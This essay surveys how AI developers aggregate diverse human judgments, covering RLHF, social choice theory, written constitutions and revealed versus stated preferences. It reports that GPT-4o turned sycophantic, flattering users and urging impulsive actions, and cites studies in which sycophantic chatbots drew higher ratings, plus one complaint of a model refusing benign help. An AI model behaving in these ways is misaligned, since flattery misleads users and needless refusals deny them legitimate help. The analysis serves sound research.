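# Aggregating Diverse Human Values for AI Alignment: Voting Rules, Mixtures of Agents, and Revealed versus Stated Preferences

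## Why learning from many people is a collective choice

AI alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Value aggregation means combining many people's judgments into one standard of behaviour for that system. Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge their models' answers, then train the models on those judgments. The judges often disagree, but a company usually trains one model for everybody, so the training has to turn conflicting judgments into a single pattern of behaviour. Any procedure that does this is an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections and committees, in a field called social choice theory.

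### How a model learns from comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. A later phase, post-training, shapes how it answers. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

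*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, forty contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer to a prompt a number meant to track how much people like it. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

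The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. For answers X and Y with scores r(X) and r(Y):

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula implies that if people choose X over Y by two to one, and Y over Z by two to one, they will choose X over Z by four to one. The combined choices of people with different outlooks may not follow this pattern.

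The final step of training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. It looks for a policy (the model's behaviour, described as a probability for each possible answer to a prompt) that earns a high average score without drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score). A larger β allows more drift. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either of two answers, and 55 in 100 annotators (the people whose comparisons or ratings serve as training data) prefer the first. The gap between the answers' Bradley–Terry scores is ln(55/45), about 0.2. With β at 1, the trained model gives the first answer 55% of the time. With β at 10 it does so 88% of the time,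 and at 20, 98%. The choice of β therefore determines whether the model reflects the annotators' nearly even split or almost always gives the majority's answer.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. Developers also train on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without relying on anyone's preferences. For open-ended requests, someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer.

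### Writing the standard down

One alternative is to write out principles and let a model apply them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's Constitutional AI does this. The developers draw a principle from a written list, the constitution, and ask the model to revise its answer to fit, repeating this several times. Then a second model is given some of the principles and two candidate answers, and picks the better answer. Its choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model.

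Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training, including to have Claude rank possible responses. The company wrote the document and asked outside experts for comments. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the result. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target for behaviour, separate from the training methods used to pursue it. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values and, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, admitted that current models do not yet fully reflect them.

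Written principles are easier to read and argue over than a reward model's parameters, but they don't remove the need to combine views. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is the product of aggregating people's opinions about principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when two principles conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly combine views among their own staff, with some consultation, such as the survey of over 1,000 people in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

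### Is disagreement noise?

The standard reward model does not depend on who made each judgment. When annotators disagree, developers commonly use the majority's label or fit a single score to all the labels. Either way, they treat each person's judgment as a slightly noisy measurement of the same quantity.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, is a respectable argument for majority voting. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it applies when people vote on a matter of fact, judge independently, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. The majority is then more reliable than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 people about 98%. This is a good reason to hire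 more annotators and follow the majority on a question like "which of these two summaries misstates the article?"

But the theorem assumes that there is a fact independent of the vote. If 55% of people think an assistant should decline a certain request and 45% think it should help, a bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that split. OpenAI concedes this point about its own documents, saying that models often work where there is no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on.

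Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, recovered the individual judgments behind two public training datasets that had previously offered only combined ones. Leaving aside cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these conflicts, length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%, and formatting and ambiguous requests were also common. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in only 14% and 24%.

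So most of these disputes are about taste and few are about ethics, but a taste for short answers is no more a mistake than a moral conviction is. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models in the usual ways and found that the models favoured one answer about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Even when the researchers trained on every annotator's label separately, the models' scores did not reflect the disagreement in the data.

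By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as labelers who had. People seem to share a standard on the broad question of whether an answer follows the instructions. The team added that more work was needed on inputs where people disagree about the desired behaviour.

Annotations also contain noise, and some of it isn't caused by inattention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people will answer a question even when they have no opinion on it, or will make up an opinion on the spot. When they dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts were fragile, but not which set was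 right, because dropping annotators also changes whose views count. The result supports checking whether a response expresses a preference at all before asking how to combine it with others.

### The vocabulary of social choice

A problem in social choice theory has a set of voters, a set of options (often called alternatives), and a profile, which lists how every voter ranks the options. An aggregation rule assigns an outcome to each possible profile. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, calls a rule that returns a full collective ranking a social welfare function, and one that returns only a winner a social choice function. In RLHF, the annotators are the voters and the possible answers to a prompt are the options.

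Theorists compare rules by stating conditions, called axioms, and working out which rules meet them. Anonymity requires that the outcome stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Neutrality requires equal treatment of the options. The Pareto condition, or unanimity, requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and responds to changed votes in the right direction. For three or more options, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no ranking rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions at once.

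A ranking is an ordinal preference, meaning that it gives only the order of the options. A utility is a number for how strongly a person values an outcome. Someone who finds two answers almost equally good and someone who finds one of them appalling may submit the same ranking. Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences had no meaning, while the economist Amartya Sen replied that good social decisions need such comparisons. Reward scores can be mistaken for utilities because they are numbers. Under Bradley–Terry, a large gap between two scores means that people nearly always choose one answer over the other, though they may not care much about the difference.

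Preferences between options also differ from values, which are the standards people use to compare those options. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators asked which answer is more helpful. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable, they can choose differently without any of them making a mistake. People can also pick the same answer for incompatible reasons and then disagree on the next prompt.

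Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from what a person chooses or does, while stated preferences are those the person reports in a survey, a rating of principles or a written instruction.

### Three answers and a hundred people

One of the contested prompts that Zhang and colleagues list asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. In their data one answer rejected the idea and another offered methods. Suppose, to make the problem small enough to follow, that a model could give one of three answers:

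- **A** says that no physical discipline is acceptable and offers none.
- **B** advises against it, but explains the mildest methods and their risks.
- **C** lists methods with no advice or warning.

Now suppose 100 people rank them as follows.

| | 55 people | 45 people |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B |
| Second choice | B | C |
| Last choice | C | A |

Head to head, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0.

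Answer A is the first choice of 55 people and the last choice of the other 45, while B is nobody's last choice. None of these people is confused, and asking another thousand like them would leave the percentages unchanged. Which answer should the model give, and must it give the same one every time?

### The case for using social choice theory

Conitzer and colleagues argue that people who train AI systems should put such questions to social choice theory instead of improvising. They start from the point that RLHF already aggregates preferences. Fitting one reward model to comparisons from people who differ combines their preferences by a rule that is hard to see and may be a bad one. Under idealized conditions, this rule gives the same ranking of answers as the Borda count, an old voting method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, also argues that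 disagreement will not go away, so developers have to choose a principled way to handle it.

The choice of voting rule can determine which option wins. In a separate example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules, each with serious defenders, produce different winners. Borda count, which awards points for position in each ranking, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which compares options two at a time and discards the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, puts B first.

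They expect that choosing deliberately will make the system fairer and more widely accepted, and make feedback on factual questions more accurate. The hope for accuracy rests on the same reasoning as the jury theorem, so it doesn't apply to the pet prompt. The paper reports no experiments and recommends no single rule. Its main contribution is a list of questions that any developer answers, knowingly or not.

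Ideally everyone an AI system affects would give input, but developers have mostly recruited people through crowdwork platforms and contracting firms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest adapting the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives.

People's feedback should take a form that is natural to give, informative about what they want, and usable in training. Free-text comments are natural and informative but were hard to train on in 2024. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy for people and usable in training, but it would not show what they want.

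An election has a list of candidates on the ballot, but in alignment the options could be answers to one prompt, probability distributions over answers, or whole models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle to applying classical social choice results, since a model is a vast array of parameters that no voter could rank.

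One proposal for combining people's input is to have a jury rank the answers to each prompt, then apply an explicit voting rule before training a reward model on the results. Another is to train a model to predict each person's ratings from facts about that person, simulate a representative population, and combine the simulated ratings. With either approach, people can inspect the rule for combining the input and object to it.

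Different communities might have different models, just as a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up. But this divides people, and it doesn't help a government that needs one system for all its citizens.

Training a model differs from holding an election, and Halpern and colleagues name two differences that limit how much of the old theory carries over. First, annotators compare only a tiny sample of the possible answers, so the reward model must estimate the rest, including the views of people nobody asked. Second, users interact with the final policy, not the reward model, so a fair rule for scoring answers can still lead to lopsided behaviour, as the arithmetic with β showed. The theory therefore needs adapting, but training still involves choosing a rule.

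Conitzer and colleagues also ask how the judgments people express relate to their actual preferences. A voting rule takes its ballots as given, and in AI training a ballot may be a click, a star rating, an hour spent talking to a chatbot or an answer to a survey.

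## Revealed and stated preferences: what each measures

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to learn what people want without asking them or guessing at their feelings. He reasoned that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she prefers the basket she bought. Inferring a revealed preference for X over Y therefore requires observing both that the person took X and that they could have taken Y. If a chatbot offers only one answer, a user who accepts it has not revealed a preference for it over other answers the chatbot might have given.

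### When choices fit a preference

Some sets of choices cannot be read this way. Suppose apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and a shopper spends £5 on one apple and two oranges when two apples and one orange would have cost £4. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £5 on two apples and one orange when one apple and two oranges would have cost £4. Each week she pays £1 more for the basket she chooses, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other. If she has some use for the spare pound, no scale of value fits both purchases.

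Economists call the rule against such circles, however many baskets they include, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases at known prices maximizes some utility function if and only if it obeys this rule. The rule tests only for consistency, so a smoker who buys a packet every day passes even if she resolves every morning to quit.

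Choices that pass the test also fit many different preferences. In the pet example, someone who picks answer A over answer B and never sees C might rank the three ABC, ACB or CAB. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, point out that complete indifference fits any finite list of choices, because a person who has to take one of two options may like both equally.

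They also prove that the candidates can converge on the true preference as the list grows indefinitely. The main condition excludes people who are indifferent across whole regions of options. Wherever a person finds one option at least as good as another, they must have a strict preference between some pair of options close by. The result still holds if the person makes mistakes, provided they pick the option they prefer more than half the time.

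### Wants and mistakes

That proviso about mistakes matters a great deal, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed by dropping it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They assume, in the observer's favour, that this knowledge of behaviour is perfect, so further watching would add nothing.

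Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is. A woman who talks to a chatbot until two every morning may want the company and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to sleep and be bad at stopping. She may have no preference and be following a habit. She might also hate every minute and have a planner that reliably leads her to do what she hates.

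Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that this doesn't help. "She wants whatever she does" is about as short as an explanation can get, while a realistic account has to record how much each bias affects each decision, for example that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so a realistic account and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The argument assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and the claim that realistic accounts are long is a well-supported conjecture.

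The same ambiguity is present in the Bradley–Terry model. Add a number k for how reliably people pick the answer they prefer:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (r(X) − r(Y))))

Suppose people choose X over Y 73% of the time. A logistic choice model, in which k sets how strongly choices follow preference scores, fits this with k = 1 and X scoring one point above Y. It fits equally well with k = −1 and X scoring one point below Y, which would mean that people prefer Y but tend to choose what they like less. Developers assume that k is positive, and they are surely right, but the assumption doesn't come from the data. They also assume that mistakes are random, so a bias that most annotators share, such as a weakness for confident-sounding answers, is recorded in the scores as a preference.

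Armstrong and Mindermann call commitments of this kind normative assumptions. People must share many of them, since they routinely agree about what someone else was trying to do and where it went wrong. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest building one in deliberately. Under "resource rationality", an observer assumes that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, expects the mistakes this would produce, and gives more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. This may well narrow the candidates to plausible ones, but it does so by adding an assumption, so it does not refute the theorem.

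Asking people what they want doesn't get around the theorem either, because their answers are also behaviour. Relying on them means assuming that people mostly know what they want and say so.

### From clicks to written instructions

A stated preference is what the person says in such an answer, taken at face value. AI developers collect both kinds of evidence and several mixtures of the two. The table orders them from the most behavioural to the most reliant on self-report.

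| Signal | What the person does | What the person has at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, session length, return visits | Uses the product | Their own time |
| Thumbs up or down | Judges an answer to their own request | They already have the answer; the rating may shape later ones |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks one of two answers | A user goes on to use the answer; a paid annotator uses neither |
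| Survey | Answers a question that somebody else wrote | Usually nothing |
| Rated principles | Scores general rules, such as "admit uncertainty" | Nothing until a developer adopts the rules |
| Written instructions | Describes the wanted behaviour in their own words | In a chatbot's settings, every later conversation; in a survey, nothing |

Whether people report a preference or make a choice doesn't determine whether they live with the consequences. A ChatGPT user who writes custom instructions is making a report and will live with the consequences, while a paid annotator who compares two answers is making a choice that won't affect them afterward.

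Researchers classify the annotator's comparison differently. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace RLHF to revealed-preference theory in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers in the field that found most use preferences as a stand-in for values they never define. Tan and colleagues call direct comparisons stated preferences. Both descriptions are partly right. The annotator does choose one option when the other was available, as Samuelson required. But Samuelson's shopper pays for her basket and eats what is in it, while the annotator didn't ask the question, won't act on the answer, and gives up nothing by picking the other one.

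Developers also tell annotators what to look for. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then combined everything into one score. Such a comparison is closer to a professional opinion, by the company's standards, about which answer would suit the person who asked. For some purposes that is better than a customer's choice, because an adviser with nothing at stake can be more impartial. But it is a poor guide to what the annotator would want from their own assistant, and it doesn't record how much better the chosen answer seemed.

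### How behaviour misleads

A party host refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this example into a mathematical model of online platforms that are meant to make their users happy but can measure only how long they stay.

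Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item, such as a post or video, and gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item it wants to go on with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until the impulsive side lets go, and each item hooks the impulsive side into one more with probability p. The expected results of a visit are:

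Benefit to the reflective side = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q describes the time the user is glad to have spent, and the part with p describes the time spent stuck. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

Put v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8, and let the platform make its content steadily harder to put down:

| p | Session length (items) | Benefit to the user |
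|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| higher | 0 | 0 |

Sessions triple in length while the user's benefit disappears. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the content that maximizes session length leaves the user with no benefit. If p rises any further, the user quits, so a platform tracking engagement would see steady improvement until its most engaged users deleted their accounts. Content that keeps the reflective side interested can also produce a session of 15 items. With p at 0 and q at 14/15, the session is that long and the benefit is 30, so session length alone can't distinguish the two cases.

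In the model, when content that hooks people is also more worth having, time spent and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the user's reflective preferences as what the user really wants. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and people who enjoy wasting an evening might dispute it. The model shows how a well-meaning platform could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

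OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from that week, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

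OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the model did well on standard tests, and users liked it in a small A/B test, which compares two versions on real users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response and later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

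OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to check the result, so a bias in that approval could get past the check. The written standard was better on this point, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs ratings alone cause sycophancy. User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem within two days.

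Controlled experiments show that people favour flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 804 people read about a dispute in which an online crowd had judged one party to be in the wrong. Participants took that party's side of the story and read an AI reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the crowd. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality and were more inclined to use the model again. The sycophantic replies also made them less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% in the reading experiment and 10% in the live one.

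Nobody had determined who was at fault in the live conflicts, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Still, quality ratings rose with agreement whether or not people had a conflict of their own at stake. So an annotator judging advice to a stranger may be less impartial than one would hope.

Evidence from ordinary use points the same way, with one exception. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude and flagged those that could leave users with false beliefs, moral judgments that weren't their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average. They also did so when they had actually taken on false beliefs, but they gave fewer than average when they had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message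 that Claude wrote and then regretting it.

A rating can reflect regret only if the person already feels it when they rate, so someone who hasn't noticed the mistake will go on approving of it. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and we can't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers. Its scores neither favoured them much nor discouraged them, a milder result than the raw ratings would suggest.

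### How reports mislead

Asking people directly avoids the problem of the unwanted potato chips, since the guest can ask for them to be taken away. But the answers depend on how the questions are asked. In a 1948 American survey, support for letting Communist reporters into the United States roughly doubled when interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Armstrong and Mindermann cite later work on the same effect as evidence that question order changes how people assess their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues' warning about opinions invented on the spot also applies here.

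People also adjust their survey answers to look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. For example, more people tell pollsters they voted than turnout records show. Few would tell a survey they want an assistant to take their side in every quarrel, yet Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the assistant that did so more highly. Experiments can measure such gaps directly by recording both what people say and what the same people choose.

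People can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied this in 1,500 written answers from PRISM, a public survey of English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. Each person described, in two to five sentences, how an AI should always behave. One researcher marked which of about fifty values each answer requested, rejected or mentioned with mixed feelings, and a second researcher independently marked a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the paper's percentages are rough.

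Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. No other trait reached 25%; friendliness, usefulness and politeness each got 22% or 23%. Most people who wanted truthfulness just wrote words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who elaborated, some wanted the AI to gather the views of all sides and let them draw their own conclusions. Others wanted reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted unpopular knowledge, free of political correctness or censorship.

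These standards all lead to the same judgment about the boiling point of water, but they may lead to different judgments about vaccines. One PRISM participant asked a model whether COVID vaccines were safe and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale establish that one popular word covers several standards, but they don't count how many people held each view, so they don't show how often the standards conflict.

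Respondents openly disagreed on two other subjects. One was how human-like an AI should be, which about 15% of them mentioned. Of these, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% didn't, and the rest were in between. Supporters asked for warmth and natural conversation, and one thought that even "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, found the imitation creepy, or feared it would replace human relationships.

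Another 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or do. Of these, 65% were in favour, mostly to prevent harm, while 23% were against, often calling them censorship. Some people with mixed feelings had practical complaints, such as a model flagging their own fiction. One said a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. These shares describe only the people who raised each subject, 229 for human-likeness and 162 for guardrails. The views of the rest are unknown, because people writing a few sentences off the top of their heads leave out what they take for granted.

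The survey's wording also influenced the answers. The question included "professional assistance vs. storytelling" as contexts in which an AI might behave differently, and respondents often drew the same distinction.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that pairwise comparisons lose much of what people told the researchers. This is true of the reasons behind a choice, which a comparison never records. The claim is less convincing for conditions such as "unless I ask for it", because annotators compare answers to a particular prompt, and a reward model trained on enough prompts with and without such a request could learn the difference. They also suggest that models keep making things up because current methods fail to pick up people's demand for accuracy. A simpler explanation is that developers know about the demand and find it hard to meet. Still, in two of 50 PRISM conversations checked,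 the user picked the answer with the most factual errors, which hints at the problem they describe.

### Preferences as evidence of values

Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at, even if developers could measure them perfectly. A preference shows which of two options a person favors, but not why. People form preferences, often on the spot, by reasoning about how values such as honesty or health apply to the case at hand.

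That makes the next choice hard to predict. Two people might both pick answer A in the pet example, one because they think hurting animals is wrong and the other because they think physical discipline doesn't work. If the next question concerns a shock collar that trainers have shown to work, the two may choose differently, and no one could have predicted that from their earlier choices.

Tan and colleagues add that some values have no common scale. A person deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may find the options neither equal nor one better than the other. If a form requires a choice, it will record a preference anyway. They would model a decision in steps rather than with a single utility function. The person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgments against one another as far as possible, and then acts.

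The objection applies most strongly to revealed preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) observes that behaviour mixes values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. A person who puts work before friends looks the same from outside whether the motive is ambition or fear of what others will think. Economists have tried to correct for this, for instance by excluding choices people made under the influence of addiction. But someone has to decide which influences count as distorting, and that can't be determined from records of choices.

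Edelman and colleagues don't think written principles solve the problem. Text can state a value without giving an AI system any structure for reasoning about it. Vague principles also tend to fail in new situations, and developers then have to patch them.

One natural reply is that developers can't observe values directly, only what people do and say, so preferences remain the evidence even if values are the goal. Tan and colleagues could accept most of this, because their own proposal infers values partly from people's decisions, supplemented by what language models have learned from human writing about how people use words like "helpful" and "fair".

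Treating preferences as the goal and treating them as evidence of what users value lead to different decisions when a rating conflicts with a considered judgment. A developer who treats preferences as the goal has no grounds for overruling a thumbs-up, however foolish the answer. One who treats them as evidence can give the considered judgment more weight, but has to defend that decision to the users whose ratings it overrides, because a company can easily claim that a user's choice doesn't reflect their real values.

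Asking annotators to explain their choices would make the discount less arbitrary. If each annotator wrote a sentence about why they picked answer A, a developer would have a better chance of getting the shock collar case right. But these explanations would be stated preferences, open to the same doubts about wording, candour and meaning as any other self-report.

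## Comparing revealed and stated preferences in the same people

Researchers can test some of these doubts by collecting both stated and revealed preferences from the same person and seeing which better predicts that person's later choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) did this with gambles in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their motivating example is a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with a dreadful layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. The traveller's past bookings might have guided the agent better than the instruction did.

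### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang recruited 267 American adults online between February and April 2026. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, where a lottery is a set of prizes with a probability for each. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose on their behalf, while they could still see their earlier choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs that closely resembled the first set.

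Two AI agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted each person's 13 new choices, one from the person's first 13 choices and the other from the prompt. Participants earned about $12 on average. Part of that came from one lottery, drawn at random from those that they or an agent had picked, so a careless prompt could cost them money.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
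|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so an agent can do much better than chance just by knowing how people tend to gamble. Given only two of a person's choices between harder pairs, the agent did as well as it did with the person's own prompt.

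The gap between 74% and 71% is statistically reliable, but it amounts to less than half a question per person. The two agents made the same prediction three times out of four. The three-point gap implies that when they differed, the agent with the choices was right about 56% of the time and the agent with the prompt about 44%.

The gap also depended on who was choosing. Some questions tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. People first choose between a sure prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. They then choose between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger, which are the original probabilities divided by four. Someone who multiplies each prize's utility by its probability must choose the same way both times, because u(small) > 0.8 × u(large) exactly when 0.25 × u(small) > 0.2 × u(large). Many people choose the sure prize in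 the first case and the chance at the larger prize in the second.

For participants who showed no pattern of this kind, the prompt predicted about as well as the choices. For those who showed all four patterns that the questions could detect, the choices predicted better by an estimated seven points or so. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain in a prompt. A rule like "Take the higher average unless the risk is big" is easy to include, but few people could write down how much they value certainty.

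Ellis and Huang think that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their main evidence is the prompts that Claude wrote to summarize participants' choices. These predicted about as well as the choices themselves and averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the prompts participants wrote. This shows that text can contain the predictive information in the choices. But because Claude worked from the choices, the result doesn't show that participants knew all this about themselves and failed to express it, and some may simply have stopped writing after two sentences.

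The agent based on choices was more accurate for 46% of people and the agent with the prompt for 28%, with ties for the rest. Ellis and Huang also had each participant pick one of the two agents to make decisions for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not reliably better than chance. The short test may explain some of this failure, because with only 13 questions a single chance match can decide which agent scores higher, even for someone who knows their own preferences perfectly. The participants' beliefs are stronger evidence of misjudgment, since those who chose the agent with the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse.

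The main results held when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the experiment covers risk, not moral questions. People can describe gambles in terms of odds and averages. They may find a moral principle easier to write down than a taste for risk, or harder to live up to. Ellis and Huang also scored the agents against new choices, the same kind of evidence that only one agent had received.

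### Paying up and pressing the button

In the lottery experiment, what people wrote mostly agreed with what they chose. Economists have long studied a case where the two differ, called hypothetical bias, which is the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real.

An early meta-analysis of 29 experiments found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three. Kanya et al. (2019) found a factor of 3.2 across 159 comparisons in 50 papers, with ratios from 0.7 to 11.8. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou et al., 2020) found a factor of about two, using 462 observations from 87 studies. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) pooled 77 studies and found a much smaller average overstatement of 21% for consumer goods.

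The type of good explains some of this spread. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias for expensive and specialist products, and in the early pooling, it was also larger for public goods than for private ones. People seem to predict their own choices best when they are buying the sort of thing they have bought before. Few people have had to spend their own money on how an AI system should treat strangers, so I would expect the bias there to be closer to that for public goods than to that for everyday purchases.

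Schmidt and Bijmolt also compared direct methods, in which people state the price they would pay, with indirect ones, which infer it from hypothetical choices between priced products. Marketing researchers had tended to trust the indirect methods more, but those overstated real payments by more than the direct ones did. Having people choose instead of naming a price doesn't remove the bias if nothing depends on the choice, as with a paid annotator's comparisons.

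Warning people about hypothetical bias helps only sometimes. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025) reviewed twelve studies of such warnings in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*. Three found that the warning worked, and four had mixed results.

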